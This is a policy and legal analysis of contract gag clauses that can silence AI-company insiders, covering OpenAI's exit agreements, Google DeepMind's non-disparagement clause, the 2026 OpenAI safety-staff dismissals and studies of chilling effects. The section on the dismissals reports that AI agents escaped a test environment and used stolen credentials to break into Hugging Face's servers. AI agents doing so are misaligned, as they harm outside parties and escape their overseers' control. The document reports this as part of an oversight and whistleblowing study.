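# Preemption of Gag Clauses That Block AI Safety Disclosure

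## What is a gag clause, and what does it mean for the law to override one?

A gag clause is a contract term that forbids, penalises or discourages disclosure, whatever the contract calls it. Gag clauses appear in employment contracts, severance packages, legal settlements and agreements between businesses, and many serve ordinary purposes. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) that such agreements can help firms protect sensitive information and their reputations. These clauses become a problem when they also cover information that a regulator or the public needs, such as evidence that a product is dangerous.

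Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the people who helped create an AI model are often the only ones able to identify its risks. If a contract keeps them quiet, there may be nobody else who can disclose those risks. A law overrides a gag clause when it removes the clause's legal force, entirely or for certain disclosures, so that the person who signed it may speak anyway.

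### The terms that can silence someone

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer watches a model fail a safety test and later resigns. The company offers her severance pay if she signs an exit agreement. The agreement and the sentences quoted from it are invented, but real contracts contain terms of each type.

It opens with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep specified information confidential: "Employee shall not disclose to any third party any non-public information about the Company's models, research or operations." The test result is non-public and a regulator is a third party, so the clause, read literally, bars her from reporting it. The drafter may not have been thinking about safety reports at all. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that companies with no wish to stop whistleblowing may still write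 very broad NDAs out of caution.

Another kind of gag clause is the non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company: "Employee shall not make any statement, whether or not true, that could harm the Company's reputation." GAO classes it as a type of NDA, but it applies even when there is no secret to keep. Even if a newspaper has already published the test result, the engineer may not say that she finds it alarming. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, for example, covered criticism based on public facts.

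A milder-looking clause imposes a duty to notify: "Employee shall give the Company's Legal Department five days' written notice before providing information to any government agency." The employee may report, but not anonymously, and the company has five days to respond before the agency receives the information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined a real version in *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (2016), which concerned severance agreements at an Atlanta building-products distributor. The agreements let departing workers reveal confidential information when the law required it, if they told the legal department first. They made no exception for workers who went to the SEC voluntarily, as whistleblowers usually do. In the SEC's view, workers had to choose between identifying themselves to the company and risking their severance.

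The agreement may also require the employee to keep it secret: "Employee shall not reveal the existence or terms of this Agreement." The engineer then cannot compare terms with colleagues, and a legislator who wants to know what AI companies make people sign will have trouble finding out. Congress addressed this practice in the *Speak Out Act*, a 2022 law on sexual harassment and assault, which includes secrecy about a settlement's existence in its definition of a nondisclosure clause.

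A forfeiture clause sets the penalty for a breach: "If Employee breaches this Agreement, the Company may cancel her vested shares and recover any severance paid." Vested shares are shares she has already earned. A variant makes her give up money she has yet to receive. BlueLinx's agreements allowed workers to file complaints with the SEC but made them waive any resulting monetary recovery, including the awards the agency pays for useful tips. Bullock and Arnold put the total of those awards at more than $2.2 billion since the SEC's programme began.

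The last kind is a pre-dispute arbitration clause, in which both sides agree, before any dispute, to use a private arbitrator instead of a court. It might read, "Any dispute between Employee and the Company shall go to confidential arbitration." The clause doesn't stop her from reporting the test, but if the company punishes her for it, no jury will hear the case, and the evidence about the model will stay out of any public court file.

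Companies can also discourage reports in other ways. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, also handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 statutes and reviews the settlements that end them. OSHA (2016) said it would not approve settlement terms that restrict or discourage protected reports. Its list of such terms, reproduced by the National Law Review, includes those that require a worker to affirm that she has never given information to the government. If she has, she must lie, turn down the settlement money or reveal that she made a report.

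### Unenforceable, void, unlawful to impose

A legislature that wants to override a gag clause can choose among several legal effects, and its choice determines who has to act and when.

The weakest override makes the clause unenforceable, meaning that a court will not apply it. Congress did this in the Speak Out Act, which bars courts from enforcing a nondisclosure or non-disparagement clause against someone alleging unlawful sexual harassment or assault, if the parties agreed to the clause before the dispute arose. This gives the worker a defence if the company sues, but it helps her less when the company has no need to sue. *Introduction to Contract Law*, a University of Iowa textbook, gives the example of a creditor who may keep collateral he already holds for a debt that has become too old to collect in court. Similarly, a company that controls an employee's shares can cancel them, leaving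 her to go to court.

A void clause has no legal effect, and neither party can rely on it. Congress used this stronger form in the *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016*, which makes a standard-form consumer contract "void from the inception" to the extent that it forbids or penalises honest reviews. The Act expressly excludes employment and independent-contractor agreements, so it would not help the engineer. The line between void and unenforceable is less clear in practice than in textbooks. An older treatise, *Classes Of Contract As To Validity*, criticises statutes and courts for often writing "void" where the context shows that one party may still choose to uphold the contract. Either label should defeat a claim against a worker sued over her NDA. Under either, the company can also leave the clause in its standard paperwork without penalty, and a reader without a lawyer may well believe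 it is binding.

Making it unlawful to impose a clause deals with that problem directly, because the company breaks the law by writing, offering or using it. The penalty is usually civil. The Consumer Review Fairness Act also forbids businesses to offer a contract containing the void term, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can bring cases. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 similarly forbids any action to impede reports about securities violations, including threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. BlueLinx paid $265,000 under that rule without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016). About 160 people had signed the revised terms, which was enough for the SEC to act even though, as the National Law Review observed, it had no evidence that the agreements had stopped anyone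 from reporting.

The drawback is that the worker depends on a regulator to act. Rule 21F-17 gives her no right to sue, as LexBlog points out, so the rule goes unenforced if the SEC does not act. A penalty also doesn't automatically void the clause. When a statute punishes a term without declaring it invalid, a judge must decide from the statute's purpose whether the term survives, according to *Illegality of Contracts* (2012) in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law. Legislatures can avoid this question by both voiding a term and penalizing its use. California already treated most noncompete agreements as void, and since 2024 it has also been unlawful for an employer to include one in an employment contract, CalCPA (2024) reports.

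### Two meanings of "preemption"

In discussions of gag clauses, "preemption" can mean that public law overrides a private contract. American lawyers more often use it to mean federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A law can do either without the other. The Consumer Review Fairness Act overrides contract terms in every state but leaves existing claims under state law intact. The Speak Out Act lets states keep enforcing their own rules on these clauses if those rules protect speech at least as well as the Act does.

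In AI policy, the two meanings of "preemption" can conflict. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, co-sponsored the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 bill that would override contracts. Bullock and Arnold also describe him as the driving force behind that year's proposal for federal preemption of state AI laws. The two positions are compatible, but a sufficiently broad federal preemption statute could void a state law that overrides gag clauses.

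### How a whistleblower law is built

Legislatures usually attach overrides to whistleblower laws, which protect people from retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm inflicted because they reported wrongdoing. These laws vary widely, but nearly all of them settle the same five matters, and a worker who fails on any of the first four may get nothing.

Whistleblower statutes differ in whom they protect. Some cover only employees, while others include former employees, applicants, volunteers or contractors. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, an outline from the U.S. House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, notes that tech workers have no dedicated federal whistleblower law and must try to qualify under statutes written for other purposes.

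The law must also define what a person may report. Violations of law almost always qualify. Dangers to the public sometimes do.

Protection can also depend on who receives the disclosure. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reports inside the company, reports to government and disclosures to the public, including the press. An engineer who is fully protected when she sends a document to a state attorney general may have no protection when she sends it to a journalist.

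Most laws do not require a whistleblower to be right. They usually require reasonable belief, an objective standard that she meets if a sensible person with her knowledge would have thought the same. Illinois's provision on public dangers requires a "good faith belief", which puts more weight on her honesty.

Finally, the law needs a remedy, such as getting the job back, lost wages or legal fees. Access to remedies varies widely between laws. According to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a worker has 30 days to file a claim under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, while a federal employee has three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act forbids retaliation but gives the whistleblower no means of seeking relief.

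A report that meets the tests of subject, recipient and belief is a protected disclosure.

### Why a worker may need both protections

A contract often still matters even when the law protects a disclosure. A ban on retaliation mainly restrains the company as an employer, but a gag clause gives it contractual rights that can outlast the job.

Suppose the engineer had stayed at the company, in a state that bans retaliation but has no rule about contracts, and reported the failed test to the right agency. The company could not legally fire her for it, but it could threaten to sue her for breaking her NDA. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds warns that protections against retaliation generally cover only the employment relationship, leaving private-sector whistleblowers open to civil lawsuits. A court might throw out the company's case on public-policy grounds, but she would still have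 to pay a lawyer to defend her.

If the state instead overrides the NDA for reports to government but does not ban retaliation, the company has no claim against her for breach of contract. It can still fire her, though, because American employers may generally fire workers for any reason the law does not forbid.

A retaliation ban can give some protection against gag clauses if it treats a lawsuit as a form of retaliation. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards* recommend immunity from civil liability for protected disclosures, and separately recommend that no agreement may waive whistleblower rights. The separation makes sense because a retaliation claim begins only after someone has spoken and suffered for it, while a gag clause can deter people from speaking at all. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who believed that using government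 channels would have breached signed confidentiality agreements, a worry that a right to sue over a later dismissal does not address.

LawAI's preferred model is a federal securities statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1514A, under which a worker's rights "may not be waived by any agreement, policy form, or condition of employment." LawAI reads this as making conflicting NDAs unenforceable. That reading is sensible, though the text protects the rights the statute grants and doesn't mention secrecy clauses by name. A legislature can leave less room for dispute by also naming the contracts, as California did in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI.

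### Dangers that break no law

These legal protections work best when a worker can point to a broken law, which is often impossible in AI safety. In a 2024 open letter calling for a "right to warn," current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

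Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose routine evaluation shows that its new model, with a little effort to get past its safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks capable of crippling critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. A creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but before one it is very uncertain whether the company has broken the law. The legal position of an employee who takes the results to the government is also very uncertain. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers her only if she reasonably believes she is reporting a violation of a law or regulation. Most states also have a judge-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy, but Wilson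 and colleagues report that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation.

One way around the problem is to find a law that happens to cover the danger. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC, partly on the theory, as Wilson and colleagues describe it, that failing to keep public safety commitments misled investors and so amounted to securities fraud. An awkward consequence of this argument is that employees would have less protection at a company that made no safety commitments, because it would have none to break.

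The more direct solution is to protect reports of danger as such, as several laws already do. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," Illinois has a similar rule for employees generally, and railroad workers are protected when they report hazardous conditions. SB 53 now gives similar protection to certain AI workers who report catastrophic risks.

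The phrase "substantial and specific" is meant to screen out vague alarm, and Bullock and Arnold concede that similar wording in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. An engineer with a failed test result should be able to meet the standard, but a colleague who thinks, based on a trend and an argument, that the company's next model may escape human control might not. A statutory override usually covers only the disclosures the statute protects, so that colleague's NDA could remain in force.

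## How have AI companies' contracts restricted what insiders can say?

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The practice went back to at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. Signatories also promised not to do anything else that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, pointed out that a former employee might breach the agreement by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public paper was poor.

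Departing employees have little reason to sign such an agreement, but OpenAI gave them one by putting their equity at stake. AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which vests over several years of work. According to aysja, OpenAI threatened to take back vested equity from anyone who refused to sign, or to make it unsellable. The equity was often worth millions of dollars.

The threat to make equity unsellable could cost a departing employee nearly as much as the threat to take it back. Shares in a listed company trade on an exchange. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that employees of private AI companies often depend instead on tender offers, which are sales that the company itself organises and controls. If the company shuts a former employee out of those sales, she still owns her equity but may have no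 practical way to sell it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the company's exit papers. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, while Gantt, a Harvard law student who has written on AI whistleblowing, puts it at about $1.7 million. After Vox published its story, OpenAI said that it had "never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign. Vox asked whether this was a change of policy, and OpenAI answered, "This statement reflects reality." Futurism wrote that the denial seemed to contradict Kokotajlo's account. About a day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation".

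The two accounts can both be true. Kokotajlo could have left expecting to lose his equity even if OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's. A company does not need to carry out a threat that nearly everyone obeys, so a record of never cancelling equity is weak evidence that the threat was harmless.

Within days, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. Outsiders still did not know who had been bound. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former staff in AI policy and safety jobs who might be bound, then removed names as people came forward. Geoffrey Irving, research director at the UK AI Safety Institute, said he had not signed. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, said OpenAI had recently released her. It appears that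 a senior figure at an outside evaluator had promised not to criticise one of the companies whose models the field most needed to evaluate. That doesn't show that the promise affected METR's work, but anyone relying on the work would have wanted to know about it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators. *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections* reports that they also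 asked for a culture that accepts open criticism.

The signatories' most demanding proposal was that companies should not retaliate against people who go public with information about risks after internal processes have failed. A company that agreed would be giving up part of its NDAs as well as its non-disparagement clauses, because the information may be confidential. According to fingaz.co.zw's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, OpenAI replied that staff could already raise concerns at regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and at leadership office hours. Both are internal channels, whereas the proposal concerned what employees may do after such channels have failed.

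In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, as The Information also recounts. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the awards that the SEC pays for tips. BlueLinx had paid a penalty over similar terms eight years earlier, under the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Even after OpenAI's retreat in May, an employee free to criticise the company in public might still have an NDA that discouraged her from sending a document to the government.

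### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

In 2026 a similar non-disparagement clause came to light at Google DeepMind in London. This one was in employment contracts, so staff had agreed to it when they joined, before they knew what they might want to criticise.

*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned that October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She then publicly criticised Google, whose parent company is worth around $3.5 trillion, knowing that her contract forbade it. In *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026), she said she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism but that "being sued by Google is different".

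The important restriction in Liguori's case was the ban on criticism, though several news outlets called the term an NDA. Google had announced its Pentagon agreement in April, and the press had covered its cloud contract with Israel for years, so a confidentiality clause alone would have left her free to say that she found both contracts abhorrent.

Her departure led colleagues to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that The Washington Post reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the two described an internal discussion of the clause that drew dozens of employees, some of whom referred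 to Orwell's *1984*. The employees wanted Google to delete the clause from the contracts they had already signed.

A Google executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise the company after leaving. Google also changed its contracts for new hires but left the old contracts as they were. A spokesperson said, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes one employee's comment from the Post: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

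The change for new hires is also smaller than some headlines implied. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) gives a more specific account than The A.V. Club, which wrote that Google had begun removing "the NDA" from new contracts. According to Radar Digital, Google removed only the part that extended the ban on criticism beyond the end of employment. If that is right, a researcher who joins today will be free to criticise Google after she leaves, but apparently not while she works there, when her information is most current. Google has not disclosed how many people signed the older version. UK whistleblowing law protects some public-interest disclosures regardless of the contract, but much of what Liguori said about military work may be opinion rather than a disclosure the law covers.

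### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

A company can also enforce secrecy by firing people, without suing anyone or invoking an exit agreement. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around 1 October 2026, and whether it had a good reason is in dispute.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Of the three, Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

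OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke its rules on information. It first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, alleging that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety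 organisation.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and they denied being the source of a leak to The Information about harder-to-monitor AI models. Their three accounts otherwise differ a good deal.

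Korbak says that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him "because of the way I communicated with METR". He answered, "Talking to METR was my job." The letter adds that the investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time", so he had followed the rules that existed at the time.

Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable by human monitors, which he could hardly do without talking to other organisations. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (quoted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*,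 a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026).

Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email, and her account involves no outside organisation. She says that the company had given her that access for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

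OpenAI's October statements did not identify the information at issue, who received it or which rule each person broke. The researchers' accounts are detailed, but the researchers are defending their own conduct, and their accounts do not include the documents that Korbak and Balesni shared. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, and he may still have sent METR something he should not have. Much depends on whether the policies were "clear", as OpenAI says, or were still taking shape during the investigation, and the public statements do not settle this. It is also unclear whether any of the three had a contract term that mattered here, since an American employer can usually dismiss someone for breaching an internal policy without relying on an NDA.

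The timing drew criticism anyway. On 12 September, Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". Koch, Turner and Scorah argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. Their argument assumes that this was the kind of sharing OpenAI had promised. Either way, safety researchers who work with outside evaluators now have good reason to want written rules on what they may share, and the three asked OpenAI to provide them.

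### What the companies publish about raising concerns

OpenAI has published more on this subject than its competitors. In October 2024 it became the first frontier AI company to release its internal whistleblowing policy, and in January 2026 it replaced that three-page document with a 13-page one.

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they report in good faith. The policy names the SEC and Congress among the authorities, and mentions the California Attorney General's hotline for reports under SB 53. It also treats "AI Safety Concerns" as a separate category, so an employee can raise a danger that breaks no law. On these points, the policy is much better than BlueLinx's notice clause.

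The freedom depends heavily on who receives the information. An "outside authority" means a regulator, law-enforcement agency, legislature or similar public body, so the term does not cover METR or a newspaper. The same policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as an example of misconduct. OpenAI's policy would therefore allow an engineer to send the results of a failed safety test to California's Attorney General, but the engineer could face discipline for sending the same results to METR without authorisation. Only the appendix for the European Union acknowledges that the law may sometimes protect disclosure to the media or civil society groups.

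When OpenAI (2026) announced the policy, it said that its confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. It cited US national security as a reason. The policy's main text does not mention non-disparagement.

The fullest outside assessment is *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises insiders at AI companies. Its founder, Karl Koch, also co-wrote the commentary on the dismissals and the article on Congress with Sayidali and Ganz, so these are not three independent judgements. AIWI had criticised the 2024 policy, and it found that the new one significantly or partially addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. Its main remaining objection is that the policy does not establish that the promise against retaliation binds OpenAI beyond what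 statutes already require. American employment contracts commonly include a disclaimer that preserves the employer's freedom to dismiss.

AIWI also warns that reporting internally can be risky, citing research in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But if most whistleblowers report internally first, most retaliation cases will involve internal reports even if reporting externally is just as risky.

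According to AIWI, Anthropic had published a narrower policy by January 2026, covering failures to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. In the 2024 version of those rules, Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and to let anyone who signed such a term disclose that it exists. The promise addresses both the ban on criticism and the secrecy around it, but only for safety.

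Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy when AIWI made its assessment. They may still have policies, and their contracts may be no worse than others. Google says it has internal channels for safety concerns. But without published policies, a researcher choosing between job offers cannot compare these companies' rules with OpenAI's, and an outsider cannot check whether the companies follow them. AIWI thinks the unpublished systems are probably no stronger than OpenAI's, which is a plausible guess.

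Although AI companies have supported voluntary policies, The Information reports that several, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against whistleblower protection laws, arguing that such laws might put trade secrets at risk.

### Promising not to enforce a clause, and deleting it

Google's promise to its former employees has some value, and Liguori welcomed it. The promise is public, so Google would badly damage its reputation if it sued one of them for criticism now. A former employee who relied on the promise and spoke out could also argue in court that Google had given up its right to object.

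She would still have to pay someone to make that argument for her. She would also have to show what the executive said and that it covered her case. The reported promise concerns criticism after leaving, so it doesn't protect a current employee. It is also unclear what "enforce" might include besides suing. A company could keep its word never to sue and still mention the clause in a lawyer's letter, or refuse to rehire someone who had broken it.

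A new executive may also be less willing to keep a predecessor's promise to staff, particularly after a damaging disclosure, whereas a company that has deleted a clause needs the employee's agreement to restore it.

People who left years ago are in the weakest position. They were not present when the company announced that it would not enforce its contracts, and if they wonder whether they may speak to a journalist, they will consult the contract they signed. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) quotes Liguori on the "distinction between what is our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". A non-enforcement promise may move the real boundary, but it changes the perceived one only for people who hear about the promise and believe it.

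It is hard to see what Google gains by keeping the old wording if it does not intend to use it. The reason may be mundane, such as the work of amending many individual contracts, but Google could avoid that work by sending every current and former employee a signed letter releasing them from the clause, much as OpenAI released most of its former staff in 2024. For someone deciding whether to speak, such a letter would be nearly as good as deleting the clause, because she could show it to her lawyer first.

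## Do gag clauses silence people even when they cannot be enforced?

A clause that no court would enforce could still keep someone quiet. Suppose the engineer with the failed safety test reads in her exit agreement that she may not disclose non-public information to any third party. The agreement doesn't mention that the law lets her report to a regulator, so she doesn't know. She fears that the company will sue her and that she will have to pay legal fees even if she wins, so she keeps the test result to herself. Silence caused by fear of consequences is called a chilling effect, whether or not those consequences could lawfully follow.

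This account requires that people consult their contracts, believe what they read, expect the company to act on it, and stay silent for that reason. Researchers have tested each of these steps, though mostly on tenants, recruiters and people reviewing their employers rather than on AI staff.

### What officials told GAO

Two House Democrats, Jan Schakowsky and Lori Trahan, requested GAO's 2026 study to learn how NDAs affect people's willingness to report wrongdoing to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other agencies. GAO interviewed officials at the FTC, the SEC, OSHA and the Internal Revenue Service, along with specialists from six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers. It looked for agencies that pay for tips, protect people from retaliation or act against restrictive NDAs, rather than choosing them at random.

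Most of the specialists said that NDAs discourage reports when they are unclear or too broad and don't specify which channels remain open. They said courts would probably not enforce such agreements, but the employees who signed them may not realise that. Two specialists mentioned the cost of the legal advice an employee may need just to find out what her NDA allows.

Some potential sources told FTC officials that an NDA prevented them from talking, and some refused to cooperate or withheld information. Others cooperated only after notifying the company under investigation, as their agreements required, which gave the company time to prepare its answers.

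This is good evidence that NDAs hinder real investigations, but it doesn't show how often. Officials don't hear from people who never make contact, and GAO had no comparison group of similar workers without NDAs. The FTC also has no power to protect its sources from retaliation, so someone who cites her NDA may be at least as worried about her job.

### Do people read the clause and believe it?

People rarely read standard contracts before signing them. Furth-Matzkin (2019) argues in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* that they are much more likely to read them once something goes wrong. In her earlier survey of Massachusetts tenants, 51% of those who had a problem with their rental looked at the lease because of it. Google DeepMind staff similarly checked their contracts after Liguori resigned.

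Sometimes the employer draws attention to the clause. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr ran an experiment with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, randomly varying whether the contract contained a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a competitor. Removing the clause increased movement between competing employers by 30–57%. Many recruiters seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job had ended. A reminder from a former employer may therefore influence workers more than signing the clause did.

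Once people read a clause, they tend to believe it. Furth-Matzkin recruited Massachusetts residents online and had each sign one of three versions of a lease. One correctly stated that the landlord was liable for damage caused by his negligence. Another said he was not liable, a term Massachusetts law does not allow, and the third did not mention liability. The participants then imagined that a leak the landlord had failed to fix had ruined their television.

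In one experiment, 105 participants were given different versions of a lease and had to say whether the landlord must pay for a repair. They could search the internet, and they earned a bonus for the right answer, which was yes. Of those whose lease stated the law accurately, 89% got it right, compared with 72% of those whose lease didn't mention liability and only 32% of those whose lease contained a void clause. The void clause also made people less inclined to check. Only 57% of that group searched the web, and barely half of those who did got the right answer. In the group with no clause, 91% searched.

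In another experiment, Furth-Matzkin asked 397 people what they would do about the television. Of those whose lease contained the void clause, 23% said they would pay for the damage themselves without contacting the landlord, compared with 2% of those whose lease stated the tenant's rights correctly. But 16% also said they would pay when the lease had no clause on liability. Deleting the void clause would therefore have closed only about a third of the gap, and closing the rest would have required replacing it with the accurate clause.

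*Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2022) found that employees tend to believe their non-competes are enforceable even when they are not. This belief makes them think their employer is more likely to take legal action and probably leads them to pass up better jobs.

### Do people speak more when the law restricts NDAs?

The best evidence on what people disclose comes from Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, in *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*. In 2019 and 2020, new laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct at work. The researchers studied millions of reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers. NDAs cover about 41% of construction workers but 70% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services. If NDAs had been suppressing bad reviews, the new laws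 should have had the most effect in industries that use them heavily. The researchers tested this by comparing each industry with the same industry in states that had not changed their laws.

Average ratings fell by about 6%, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary by the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more in the "Cons" section and no more in the "Pros" section. They also became less likely to hide details such as their job title, by about 20% in the researchers' 2022 draft. If workplaces became worse just as the laws took effect, that could explain the lower ratings but not why reviewers became more willing to reveal such details.

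The draft also found signs that workers filed more complaints with OSHA and with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination. These complaints are the closest parallel to an AI safety report because they went to regulators.

All three laws also banned retaliation, so some of the increase may have come from workers who felt safer in their jobs rather than less bound by their NDAs. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the changes in ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs, which peaked around the time the laws passed.

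The effects extend beyond Glassdoor. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened NDAs, the press published more about the affected companies, and in a more negative tone. Most of the increase was in stories about legal issues and corporate social responsibility. Employees were presumably talking to journalists more, but the researchers could see only the articles, not their sources.

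deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft, looked at a broader group of 13 states, many of which had restricted NDAs only in harassment cases. They compared sites belonging to the same company in states with and without the new laws, and found that workplace safety improved where the laws applied. Their explanation is that employers have more reason to fix problems when they cannot hide them.

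These studies show that NDAs suppress information. They are weaker evidence that *unenforceable* NDAs suppress it, because courts might have enforced many of the clauses before the laws changed. They also show that workers know something about the law, since a change nobody had heard of could hardly have led anyone to speak more openly. The case that void clauses silence people rests more on the experiments about belief and on what officials and specialists told GAO.

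### Other reasons to stay silent

An engineer might stay silent even without a gag clause. She may feel loyal to her colleagues, want another job in a small industry, own shares that would lose value in a scandal, or doubt that anyone would act on her report. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements tied a ban on criticism to equity worth millions, so no one can tell from the signers' silence whether the ban or the equity mattered more.

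The state laws help rule out some of these explanations. Workers in California had no obvious reason to become less loyal, or to care less about their shares, when the law on NDAs changed in 2019. Other legal changes let researchers study particular fears separately.

One of these is the fear of being sued. Many states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let defendants seek early dismissal of lawsuits aimed at speech on public matters. deHaan and colleagues cite research by Böke and others finding that such laws led employees to disclose more credible negative information about their workplaces. The laws don't change employment contracts, so making lawsuits less threatening was apparently enough to get more people to speak.

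Fear of dismissal also matters, apart from any gag clause. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that workplace injuries fell substantially after states barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for injuries. These rules did not address gag clauses. The researchers measured injuries rather than reports, so the link to speech is indirect.

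People who doubt that anyone would act on a report may be more willing to make one after seeing a regulator deal with a similar problem. deHaan and colleagues cite a study by Heese and Leonelli, which found that press releases from regulators increased whistleblower tips at similar workplaces.

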